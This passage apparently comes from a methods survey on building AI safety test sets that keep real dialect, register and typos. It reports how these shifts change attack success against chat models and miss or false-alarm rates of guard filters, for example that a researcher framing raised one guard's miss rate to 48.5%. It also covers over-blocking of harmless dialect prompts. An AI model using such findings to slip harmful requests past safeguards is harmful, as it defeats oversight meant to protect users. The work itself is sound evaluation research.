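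### A judge that misses most unsafe replies

The choice of judge can reverse the models' ranking. PolyGuard, another guard that Abdelnasser and colleagues tried as a judge, rated Karnak the safest of the three Arabic models, with unsafe replies to 0.8% of prompts, and ALLaM the least safe, with 2.0%.

People labeled 610 of the 1,440 replies unsafe, and the judges were checked against those labels. PolyGuard caught 6.7% of the unsafe replies. It labeled 59.0% of all replies correctly, but calling every reply safe would have achieved 57.6%. Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% of the unsafe replies and Qwen3Guard caught 89.0%. A majority vote of the three caught only 28.5%, because PolyGuard and Llama Guard 4 usually both missed the unsafe replies.

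Qwen3Guard's published accuracy implies that it flagged about 18% of the replies that people considered safe, so some of the attack success rates above may be too high. These errors are less likely to explain the differences between dialects, because 98.5% of the replies in the sample were in standard Arabic, whatever variety the prompt was in.

### Casual Bangla and newspaper Bangla

Machine-made dialect raised attack success for most of these Arabic models, but casual style seems to lower it in Bangla. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) built BanglaSafe, a test set of 879 prompts about harms in Bangladesh such as dowry violence and mobile-payment fraud. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line.

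The prompts put each request in several forms, including the formal Bangla of newspapers and the colloquial Bangla, mixed with English, that young people use in text messages. Across 18 chat models, the formal prompts drew unsafe or partly unsafe replies 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the colloquial ones. All but one model did worse on the formal version.

About two thirds of the gap came from partly unsafe replies, which name tactics or channels but give no instructions that someone could directly follow. Fully harmful replies were less common for both types of prompt, at 13.5% for formal prompts and 7.7% for colloquial ones.

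If the gap comes from style alone, rewriting casual Bangla prompts as formal Bangla will make chat models look less safe than they are. Islam and colleagues interpret the gap that way, describing the two versions as the same content in different registers. But the formal prompts are also framed as newspaper investigations, while the colloquial ones are pleas for help from a friend or someone in an emergency. A model might respond more to the purpose of the message than to its grammar.

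The study's explanation supports this alternative. In a sample of 200 unsafe or partly unsafe replies to formal prompts, 194 were written as news reports, often with a byline and section headings. The models apparently treated the prompt as a writing assignment. BanglaSafe lacks the formal pleas for help and casual requests for an investigation needed to separate the effects of style and purpose.

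Results for its other forms also suggest that purpose matters. A third Bangla version is as formal as the newspaper version but comes from an official handling a case. For the same requests, its rate of unsafe or partly unsafe replies was 6.8 points lower. In English, adding a claim that the writer was a researcher raised Llama Guard 4's miss rate on the prompts from 7.5% to 48.5%, with no change of dialect.

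The paired prompts also sometimes differ in other ways. In one published pair about trafficking, the casual version adds a graphic detail about a victim, and the "formal" version contains many English words in Latin letters.

The study is therefore good evidence that rewriting a casual message as a newspaper inquiry changes the score, but weak evidence about the effect of making only the grammar formal and leaving the plea for help intact. A language model asked to "write this formally" could do either, so a test-set maker who uses one should check whether it changed the message's apparent purpose.

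### Chat models and guards can disagree about the same rewrite

Translating a casual Bangla message into an ordinary English question also standardizes it. The table compares attack success rates for seven of the 18 models, counting partly unsafe replies as successes.

| Chat model | Colloquial Bangla | Newspaper Bangla | Direct English question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0% | 87.9% | 14.5% |
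| Gemma 4 26B | 68.4% | 90.8% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.5% | 32.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.7% | 37.9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.3% | 91.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.6% | 77.0% | 87.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 45.8% | 63.3% | 50.4% |

On average, English questions got unsafe replies only about 5 points more often than colloquial Bangla prompts. But translating the casual prompts into English would make Gemini 2.5 Flash look 55 points safer and Qwen3 8B look 36 points less safe. The prompts' purpose may again explain part of these gaps, because the English prompts are plain questions rather than pleas for help.

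Guard models, unlike most chat models, did better on formal prompts. When Islam and colleagues gave guards only the prompts, Llama Guard 4 missed 11.1% of the colloquial ones and 3.4% of the newspaper ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 17.5% and 9.9%. Rewriting the colloquial prompts as newspaper inquiries would therefore lower each guard's miss rate by nearly 8 points but make most chat models look worse. BanglaSafe has no harmless prompts for comparison, so the guards may just be more likely to flag any text that resembles crime reporting.

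Standardizing can also replace local words with ones that safety training covers better. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh and found one match, the word "dowry". "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but the local name for pills containing it never did. Substituting the general term makes a prompt clearer to outsiders but may also make it easier for a guard to recognize.

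### Harmless prompts that filters flag because of dialect

The harmful prompts above don't test how models respond to harmless questions in dialect. Abdelnasser and colleagues removed every AraSafe prompt labeled safe, so their set can't test whether a model refuses ordinary questions in Moroccan Arabic.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, also tested harmless prompts. They audited three filters that screen requests to image generators: the open models NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation service. They started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in five dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

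| Variety of English | NSFW-T false alarms | NSFW-T misses | LatentGuard false alarms | LatentGuard misses | OpenAI misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
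| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T flagged 43.75% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, compared with 15.58% of the standard versions. If a test set's maker standardized those prompts, the reported false alarm rate would be about a third of the rate that people who write in Chicano English would experience. As with Granite Guardian and typos, a set with only harmful prompts would also hide the problem.

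OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety but missed somewhat more of the harmful ones in four of the five dialects. It also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% vs. 31.9%) and fewer in Egyptian than in standard Arabic (25.2% vs. 27.7%).

Indian English left NSFW-T's false alarm rate almost unchanged, and Jamaican English halved it, so results for one dialect can't be assumed to hold for another.

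#### Dialect or just unfamiliar text

A filter might react to any unusual text, so Kim and colleagues added a control with typos. They represented each prompt as a vector using CLIP, a model that relates text to images, and added typos to the standard prompt until its vector had moved as far as the dialect version's. These typos changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point. The typos also made the filter miss more harmful prompts, while most of the dialects made it miss fewer.

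Unfamiliar text explains part of the effect for OpenAI's service. Its misses rose by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos that changed the text by a matching amount raised them by 2.8 points. LatentGuard's results are less consistent. Typos raised its false alarms by 2.5 to 5.2 points, while dialect raised them by 2.7 to 4.8 points in three varieties and lowered them in Chicano and Indian English.

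The rewriting sometimes changed more than dialect, which the control can't show. In one harmless prompt, an "unmade bed" became an "unmade bed all messed up". In another, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". The added words may have affected NSFW-T's results.

The largest false alarm figure is also the least certain. On CLIP's similarity scale, the harmless Chicano English prompts averaged 0.61 with their originals, only slightly more than the 0.56 average for two different standard prompts from the same category. Kim and colleagues had another model translate the dialect prompts back and found almost no change in content or toxicity. But no native speakers checked the text, which the authors note may reproduce stereotypes.

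A safeguard can also over-block by spoiling an image instead of refusing to make it. PromptGuard, another safeguard in the study, changes the vectors that guide the image generator. By a rough measure of whether the image still matched the request, it spoiled about 20% of harmless images for standard prompts and 40% to 50% for dialect prompts. A user who gets the wrong image may not know that a safety system caused it.

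When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English, its false alarm rates in dialect differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. Including 1% dialect prompts in the training data reduced that difference to about 0.1 points. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and test prompts, so a filter for real users might need more varied examples.

### Dialect in the models that train chat models

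Some of a chat model's reaction to dialect may come from a reward model, which scores possible replies during training. Developers train the chat model to produce replies that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A program translated the prompts and replies into African American English using fixed rules for grammar and spelling.

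All 17 models chose the better reply less often in the translated version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models.

The mistakes could make a chat model either too strict or too permissive. For a question about where to euthanize a sick dog, one reward model scored a supportive, practical answer above a refusal when the replies were in standard English, but scored the refusal higher when they were in African American English. When someone asked for a partner's phone PIN, another reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in African American English it scored the reply that gave the PIN higher. Mire and colleagues did not train chat models with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of the error would carry over.

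Simulated dialect can greatly affect a finding. Mire and colleagues compared models' scores for single texts in standard English and African American English. With a program's translations, all 17 models scored standard English higher. With 2,365 pairs that people had written, only six scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference.

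The human-written pairs don't refute the first result, because they were mostly social media posts without a prompt, unlike the text that reward models normally score. But the translations may have sounded odd. Speakers of African American English rated text from one of the translation programs 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 3.01 for sounding natural.

### Whether fewer refusals are a harm or a benefit

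Dialect speakers may also meet fewer refusals than other users. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that writing in dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". They asked two chat models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity, for example "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English. The sentence openings were always in standard English.

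One of the models, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma 3 12B alone. Nearly 98% of the responses counted as refusals were "soft", meaning the model neither did the task nor cited a policy. Often it asked for the full prompt.

| How the user wrote | Soft refusals, out of about 2,200 |
| --- | --- |
| Stated that he was Black, in standard English | 630 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
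| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

African American English drew slightly more refusals than standard English with no stated identity, so these counts don't support the idea that the dialect helps prompts avoid refusal. The large drop from 630 to 116 reflects the missing biography more than the dialect. Singlish did draw fewer refusals, but each dialect had only one instruction template, so the wording of the Singlish template could be responsible. Asking for the full prompt is also a reasonable response to half a sentence and may have little to do with safety training.

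Haq and Saldías also found that replies to dialect instructions were slightly more negative in tone, and they leave open whether this is good or bad for users. Dialect speakers may be getting frank information that the model withholds from others, or they may be losing protection from hostile or upsetting content.

For the questions in this study, the first view is more convincing. The prompts were harmless, and a user is better off getting an answer than being asked to repeat the question. The difference in tone was small, at 0.016 for Singlish and 0.006 for African American English on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference also came from replies stating facts accurately. In one example, a reply to a dialect instruction stated that a former congressman had gone to prison for corruption, while replies to users who gave their identity referred vaguely to legal trouble.

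The second view would be stronger if the same models also answered harmful requests more readily when the requests were written in dialect, which Haq and Saldías did not test.

### Why the prompts need dialect labels

An evaluator who keeps dialect prompts in their original form may still miss the problem by reporting only an overall rate. Suppose that 5% of the harmless prompts in a test set are in Chicano English and the rest are in standard English. With the error rates above, NSFW-T would flag 17.0% of them as written and 15.6% after standardization. These overall rates differ by only 1.4 points, even though the filter's false alarm rate is 28 points higher for the Chicano English prompts than for their standard versions.

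Finding the gap requires a separate false alarm rate for each dialect, which takes dialect labels, which AraSafe lacks, and enough prompts in each dialect. If a dialect makes up 5% of a set with 400 harmless controls, it has only 20 of those prompts, and a measured rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about 22 points. A maker who wants to report on a dialect will therefore have to collect more prompts in it than a random sample of users' messages would supply.

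## Keeping the original wording, or restoring noise once it is lost

Dialect labels and most other information about noise are easiest to add while the raw prompts are still available. Once someone has overwritten a user's message, nobody can tell which errors it contained. Test set makers who have raw prompts should therefore save each one exactly as it arrived and put everything else in separate fields.

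*TRACER* (2026), which trains a model to imitate the customers of an online service, keeps the original wording of its chat logs. The researchers used a language model to label each customer message with its likely intent, and stored the label next to the original text. When a label conflicted with the conversation, they flagged or regenerated the label and left the conversation unchanged.

### A complete record

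This record is for an invented, harmless prompt in Hindi and English.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Original (restricted access) | hi im priya frm nashik, mera fridge thik se cool nhi kar rha since tuesday, plz tel me kya karu |
| Published text | hi im kavya frm nagpur, mera fridge thik se cool nhi kar rha since tuesday, plz tel me kya karu |
| Gloss for annotators | Hi, I'm Kavya from Nagpur. My fridge hasn't been cooling properly since Tuesday. Please tell me what to do. |
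| Uncertain readings | None |
| Languages and script | Hindi and English, all in Latin letters |
| Noise tags | Romanization; code-mixing; deliberate respelling ("frm", "plz"); probable typos ("tel", double comma); casual register |
| Edit 1 | "priya" to "kavya"; personal name; editor A, 3 March |
| Edit 2 | "nashik" to "nagpur"; home town; editor A, 3 March |
| Label | Harmless; two annotators agreed |
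| Earlier turns | None needed |
| Source | Chatbot log, phone app; the user consented to publication |

The gloss is a plain paraphrase for the annotators only. It can be wrong, so the record needs a place to note doubtful readings. If a prompt has two plausible meanings, the maker can keep a gloss for each and have annotators label both.

Software can change a message before anyone edits it. Spreadsheets capitalize words, word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and import scripts may trim spaces, drop emojis or merge a letter with its separate accent mark. The safest copy of the original is one made before the text passes through any of these programs.

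The replacement name and town have the same alphabet, capitalization and length as the originals, and the surrounding text is unchanged. A placeholder such as "[NAME]" would protect the user equally well, but users don't type placeholders, and a guard may react to one. Some names have to stay. If a prompt asks for false claims about a particular politician, replacing the name with an unknown person's may change the label.

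A program can detect unlogged changes by applying the logged edits to the original prompt and comparing the result with the published text. Reviewers can also check the log for spelling fixes recorded as privacy edits.

A prompt can have several tags, and annotators need a way to mark a tag as uncertain, since "tel" could be a typo or a deliberate abbreviation. A program can tag which alphabet a prompt uses, but a person who knows the dialect has to identify it.

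### When spelling or dialect identifies the writer

Replacing names doesn't hide a writer whose spelling is distinctive, especially across many prompts. Someone who always types "defanitly" and ends sentences with two commas may have done the same on a public forum under their own name.

The simplest protection is to limit how many prompts each writer contributes and to leave user codes out of the published version. The limit also improves the test. In *WaLLM*, eight people sent most of one group's typed queries, so an uncapped sample would mainly show how a guard handles their spelling. The restricted copy should keep the user codes, because an evaluator needs them to account for repeated prompts from the same person.

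The test set's maker can count how many writers in the log use an unusual misspelling. If only one does, an editor can replace it with a common error of the same kind, such as "definately", and record the change. The published prompt then still has a spelling error, though not the user's own.

Rewriting the grammar of a dialect prompt would remove what the prompt was meant to test. The greater risk of identifying the user usually comes from a combination of details, such as a rare dialect, a small town and an unusual event. An editor can change the town and the event, and give the dialect a broad tag such as "Levantine Arabic" instead of naming a district.

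If that isn't enough, the maker can keep the prompts private, run other people's models on them and publish only the scores. Outsiders then can't inspect the labels, which is a serious drawback for a test set. But this is better than exposing someone who wrote about abuse or self-harm in a dialect with few speakers, or dropping such prompts and reporting a score that leaves those speakers out.

### Four ways to add noise to clean prompts

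Many test set makers have only clean prompts, because researchers wrote them or someone discarded the originals. Adding noise can produce prompts that users might have typed, but it can't recover what a particular user typed. The four usual methods differ in how realistic the results are.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random character edits | Almost nothing | Low | Produces errors that few people make, such as "rqce" for "rice" |
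| Keyboard-based typos | Almost nothing, if a program covers the language | Fair for slips on a physical keyboard | Leaves out misspellings by sound, slang and autocorrect errors |
| Rewriting by a language model | Small fees, plus human review | Varies widely | Text is too long and polite, or milder than the original |
| Rewriting by native speakers | Several minutes of paid work per prompt | Probably the highest | A few writers repeat their own habits or exaggerate the dialect |

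Researchers have long added random errors to text. In 1998, *Towards a single proposal is spelling correction* used a program that made about one random error in every 20 words. It also used magazine text with genuine errors, but notes that such text is hard to obtain and mark up. According to the 2025 survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, researchers still customarily add artificial misspellings to standard datasets.

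### How MulTypo makes a typo

MulTypo, the program used in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, adds typos in four steps and uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages.

1. It multiplies the number of words by a typo rate that the user chooses, and rounds to a whole number. At a rate of 10%, the nine-word question "Why does my rice keep sticking to the pot?" gets one typo.
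2. It picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, which makes "sticking" twice as likely as "my". It skips numbers and one-letter words, and halves a word's weight after each typo.
3. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the last letter is twice as likely as the second.
4. It replaces, deletes or swaps letters (28% of the time each) or inserts one (15%). New letters come from the keys immediately to the left or right. Two letters can swap only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.

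MulTypo's developers asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had MulTypo's typos, and the other half had the same four kinds of edit made without regard to keyboard layout. English speakers judged 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, but slightly worse in Arabic, with 6.0 compared with 6.6.

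None of the sentences had real typos, so the test shows that MulTypo is more convincing than random editing, but not how closely it resembles real typing. Repeating the test with real typos added would cost very little, since the developers paid most participants about £1 each.

MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards. Phone users make different mistakes, and autocorrect turns some of them into correctly spelled wrong words. MulTypo doesn't support Chinese, which people usually type by sound before choosing the characters from a list.

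### Simulated and real spelling errors

The developers also compared MulTypo's errors with real ones taken from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. They put each kind of error into the same test questions in four languages and tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on them. The table shows its scores on reading comprehension and arithmetic with typos in 10% or 70% of the words.

| Source of errors | Reading, 10% | Reading, 70% | Arithmetic, 10% | Arithmetic, 70% |
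| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random edits | 74.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 73.1 | 52.7 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 76.6 | 61.9 | 53.8 | 38.8 |

At a typo rate of 10%, MulTypo affects arithmetic about as much as the real errors from Wikipedia do, while random edits do more damage. At 70%, MulTypo is much milder than either. Across five tasks at typo rates of 40% and 70%, it was the mildest of the three in nine of ten comparisons, although its developers describe its effects as generally falling between those of the other two. Part of the gap may arise because some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers alone, which may make it milder on arithmetic.

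Other evidence comes from older translation systems. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and inserted them into transcripts of TED talks. They also made versions in which one letter in every word was replaced with a neighboring key. The table gives BLEU scores for one system's French-to-English translations. BLEU rates translation quality from 0 to 100 by overlap with a human translation.

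| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| With keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| With real misspellings | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |

The real misspellings affected only about 41% of the words, so the first row doesn't show that keyboard typos are harder. In the second row, training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the damage from keyboard typos but gave no protection against real misspellings. A guard trained and tested on typos from one program may have the same weakness.

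Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. About a third were misspellings by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. Only a few were key swaps. An English example of a misspelling by sound is "definately", which a program that replaces letters with neighboring keys would almost never produce.

The bottom row overstates how well training on real errors prepares a model for new ones. The misspellings came from a fixed list that averaged fewer than three per word, so the system had often seen the test errors during training.

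*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found more transfer from artificial errors to natural ones. Training on a mixture of artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to natural misspellings. It had no significant effect on MTNT, a test set of Reddit comments whose noise also includes slang and casual grammar. Simulated typos therefore seem to be a partial substitute for real misspellings and a poor one for casual writing. Current language models may handle real misspellings better than these systems did, because their training data contains many of them.

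A test-set maker can also insert real misspellings from a list, as Belinkov and Bisk did. This captures errors based on how words sound, but the list will lack many words. Theirs covered at most half the words in the Czech test text, and a safety test set needs entries for words that rarely appear in Wikipedia corrections or students' essays.

### Simulated and real users

A language model can imitate casual style and typos, but its output often doesn't match how people write to chatbots. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared about 1,000 real English conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Some simulators had only a generic persona ("a human user"), while others had a detailed one suited to the task. Another simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. The researchers counted errors with a rule-based grammar checker.

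| Writer | Words per conversation | Vocabulary diversity | Error rate | Distance from real error distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 150 | 59 | 9.2 | |
| UserLM | 90 | 21 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 153 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 130 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic persona | 418 | 112 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 113 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

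GPT-5.2 with a generic persona nearly matched real users' average error rate, so language models don't always write too correctly. But it wrote more than four times as many words as real users and spread its errors differently across conversations, as the last column shows. Checking only the average error rate would miss both problems. UserLM came closest on errors but used a much narrower vocabulary than real people. It also had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of many of the real conversations.

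The real conversations came from the non-toxic part of WildChat, so the results may not apply to harmful prompts. Inventing a whole conversation is also harder than rewriting an existing prompt. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) offers a closer comparison, pairing 998 real WildChat messages with a language model's version of each. A judge model rated how much each message sounded like a user, from 1 to 5, and the real messages averaged 4.07, compared with 2.94 for the model's versions. The real message won 63% of the comparisons and lost 12%.

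Better instructions make simulated users only somewhat more realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. The researchers told it to be terse, had it revise its own instructions repeatedly, and showed it real examples. These changes brought the average lengths closer, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 would mean guessing. Test-set makers can use the same test on their own rewrites if they have some real prompts for comparison.

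Training a model on real messages reproduces noise better than prompting one does. In *TRACER*, annotators compared real and simulated customers and flagged samples that lacked human imperfections such as typos and fillers. They flagged 94% to 99% of the samples from three prompted models, 12% from a model trained on real chats, and 3% from the finished system. The annotators' guide listed typos as a human cue, so these figures partly reflect how often each model made typos. Training requires thousands of real conversations, and a test maker who has those may not need simulated prompts.

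Besides length and typos, simulated users differ from real ones in politeness and in how much information they volunteer. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote about as many words per turn as people did, but they used phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of turns, compared with 20% for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered everything the agent needed. Tests with simulated users can therefore overstate a system's performance even when the messages are the right length.

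Asking a model for casual style can also make a prompt longer. *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to help turn written prompts into spoken style, and their average length rose from 15.7 to 20.3 words. The extra length may suit a dictated request, but many people who type casually leave words out.

Native speakers can avoid most of these problems, although little direct evidence shows how closely their rewrites resemble real prompts. In safety test sets, their role is often to check machine output. For *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, annotators checked machine-translated prompts for unnatural phrasing and changes of meaning. SalamahBench's generated dialects and BanglaShield's machine-made romanization were checked even less by humans.

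When native speakers write the prompts, it probably helps to describe the situation and have them type the request on their own phones, because someone who edits a finished English sentence is likely to keep its structure. Several writers should share the work so that the prompts don't reflect only one person's habits. At three minutes per prompt, 440 prompts in one variety would take 22 hours, which a small team could manage for a few varieties but not for twenty.

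### Choosing a noise rate

The amount of restored noise should match the traffic that the system will receive. A developer with access to a log can draw a random sample of messages and have people count the errors in each one, separately for each language and type of device. A spell checker can help find possible errors, but its count is too unreliable to use directly. If 12% of 500 sampled messages contain a typo, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

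The average typo rate isn't enough, because real typos are spread unevenly across messages. Suppose that in a sample of ten-word messages, 88% have no typos, 8% have one, 3% have two and 1% have three. The average is 0.17 typos per message, or 1.7% of words. If the maker enters 1.7% in MulTypo, the tool will round 0.17 down to zero and leave every ten-word prompt clean, although 12% of the sampled messages have typos. At 10%, it will put exactly one typo in every prompt, although only 8% of the sampled messages have exactly one.

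The solution is to choose the number of typos for each prompt from the observed distribution. Alternatively, the maker can produce versions of every prompt with zero, one, two and three typos, and weight the results by how common each number is. If a guard's miss rates on those versions are 3%, 8%, 14% and 20%, its expected miss rate in use is

0.88 × 3% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.03 × 14% + 0.01 × 20% = 3.9%

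A test with one typo in every prompt would have given 8%. Many published tests use at least that much noise. Zhang and colleagues, for example, altered one word in ten. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their scores don't estimate how often a system fails with ordinary users.

The harmless controls also need noise, at the rate observed in harmless traffic. Without a separate noise count for harmful messages, the best default is the same rate for both.

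### Checking that the meaning and the label survive

When a rewrite makes a harmful prompt harmless, the resulting scoring error looks like an effect of noise. Suppose a guard misses 5% of 200 clean harmful prompts, and rewriting accidentally makes 16 of them harmless. The guard correctly labels those 16 as safe, but they count as misses because they are still marked harmful in the test set. Even if noise has no effect on the other 184, the measured miss rate rises from 5% to about 12.6%.

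Translation can make a harmful prompt harmless. For *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a native speaker reviewed the 19 of 256 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian, and found that two had become harmless. One asked in English how to "take advantage of marginalized groups" in business, but the Latvian version asked about using the advantages of those groups. About a tenth of the apparent failures were therefore due to errors in the translated prompts.

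Automatic translation doesn't always introduce such errors. Annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual chat model, were told to flag any prompt that translation had made harmless, and they flagged none. The prompts came from AdvBench, which consists mostly of blunt commands that may be harder to mistranslate than a phrase with two meanings.

Reviewing only the apparent failures, as in the Latvian case, is quick. It finds harmful prompts that became harmless but misses refused prompts whose meaning changed in some other way. In a more complete check, one person reads the noisy version without seeing the original, says what it asks for, and labels it. A second person then compares that answer with the original request. If there isn't time to check everything, the test set's maker can review every prompt whose outcome changed and a random sample of the rest. If a sample of 100 contains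 no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%.

Restricting what the rewriter can change also helps. Zhang and colleagues split each prompt into an instruction and the material it applied to, altered only the instruction, and then reviewed all the prompts by hand. In a safety test set, however, keeping typos out of the word that reveals the harm would avoid label errors but also exclude the typos most likely to matter. The test set's maker should allow typos in that word and check that a reader can still recognize it.

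Using guard models to check the labels can make the test too easy. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only prompts that two models agree are harmful, which is a reasonable way to get reliable training data. In a test set, the same rule would remove every harmful prompt that either model misses. If one of those models were later tested on the remaining prompts, its miss rate would be zero by construction.

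### When the rewriting model refuses or softens a prompt

A language model asked to add noise can also refuse some prompts, as happened during the making of SalamahBench, and skipping those prompts would make the noisy set milder than the clean one. Dropping failures is common in other research. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), for instance, drops prompts that a model failed to complete or paraphrase within its length limit, and where it uses output from two models, it keeps only the prompts that worked for both. In a safety test set, that rule would leave only requests that none of the rewriting models refused.

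Losing explicit requests may raise a guard's miss rate, because they are usually the easiest to catch. The remaining set would also provide little evidence about the requests that could do the most damage, and comparing it with the full clean set would confuse the effect of noise with the effect of the missing prompts.

Sending harmful prompts to a different tool avoids some refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used a guard model to identify unsafe items, about 5% of the data, and sent them to Google's conventional translation service, which doesn't normally refuse. Unsafe items the guard missed would still have gone to the language model, so this method also needs a check for refusals. Test-set makers whose prompts already have harm labels can use those instead of a guard model.

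Softening may be a bigger problem than refusal, because the output looks like a successful rewrite. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences, many of them offensive, three times each, without asking it to tone anything down. It refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts, or 0.3%. But when ten linguists rated a sample without knowing which sentences were paraphrases, only 16% of the sentences in the most offensive category stayed there after paraphrasing. About half dropped two levels on a four-level scale, to "informal".

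These sentences were offensive but didn't ask for harmful help, and a model could remove an insult without changing what someone is asking for. The result is still a strong reason to compare rewrites with the originals instead of only counting refusals. Human raters should do at least part of that comparison. When Ferrara and colleagues had six open language models rate the sentences, the best agreed with the linguists only 52% of the time. Three tended to give the paraphrase the same rating as the original, so they would have overlooked much of the softening.

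The edit log can also record these failures. If a model refuses to rewrite a prompt, the record stays in the set with the model's name and the reason for the failure. Its noisy version is left blank until another tool or a person supplies the text. The maker can then publish the number of refusals and softened rewrites in each harm category. If 2% of the fraud prompts are missing but 30% of the weapons prompts are, readers will know not to rely on the noisy score for weapons.

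## Measuring how much cleaning changed the score

A test-set maker who has saved the raw and cleaned versions of each prompt can run a guard on both and calculate inflation, the raw miss rate minus the cleaned miss rate. Prompts the maker dropped have no cleaned version, so inflation leaves them out and can understate the full effect of cleaning.

### Dropped prompts and rewritten prompts

Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful prompts. The test set's maker drops 200 for being garbled, very short or in the wrong language, and cleans the other 800. These are invented results for one guard.

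| Harmful prompts | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All raw prompts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Raw prompts kept | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Cleaned versions of those kept | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Cleaning lowered the miss rate by 5 percentage points in total, which splits into two parts:

selection part = all raw − raw kept = 10% − 8% = 2 points

rewriting part = raw kept − cleaned = 8% − 5% = 3 points

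Rewriting the prompts inflated measured robustness. If the test set's maker restored the original spelling of the 800 prompts, the published miss rate would rise by only 3 points and would still be 2 points too low.

The guard missed 36 of the 200 dropped prompts, or 18%. The selection part equals the share of prompts dropped times the difference in miss rate between dropped and kept prompts, which here is 0.2 × (18% − 8%), or 2 percentage points. Measuring it requires labels for the dropped prompts, or at least for a random sample of them. Prompts with no clear label stay out of all three rows.

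Selection can also change the miss rate for reasons unrelated to noise. For example, removing WildChat's 3,903 copies of one pasted prompt lowers a guard's miss rate if the guard misses that prompt and raises it if the guard catches it. A maker who recorded why they dropped each prompt can calculate how much each reason changed the miss rate.

### From test scores to expected misses

The weighting used earlier for prompts with different numbers of typos also works for different kinds of noise:

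expected miss rate = sum over kinds of noise of (share of harmful prompts × miss rate)

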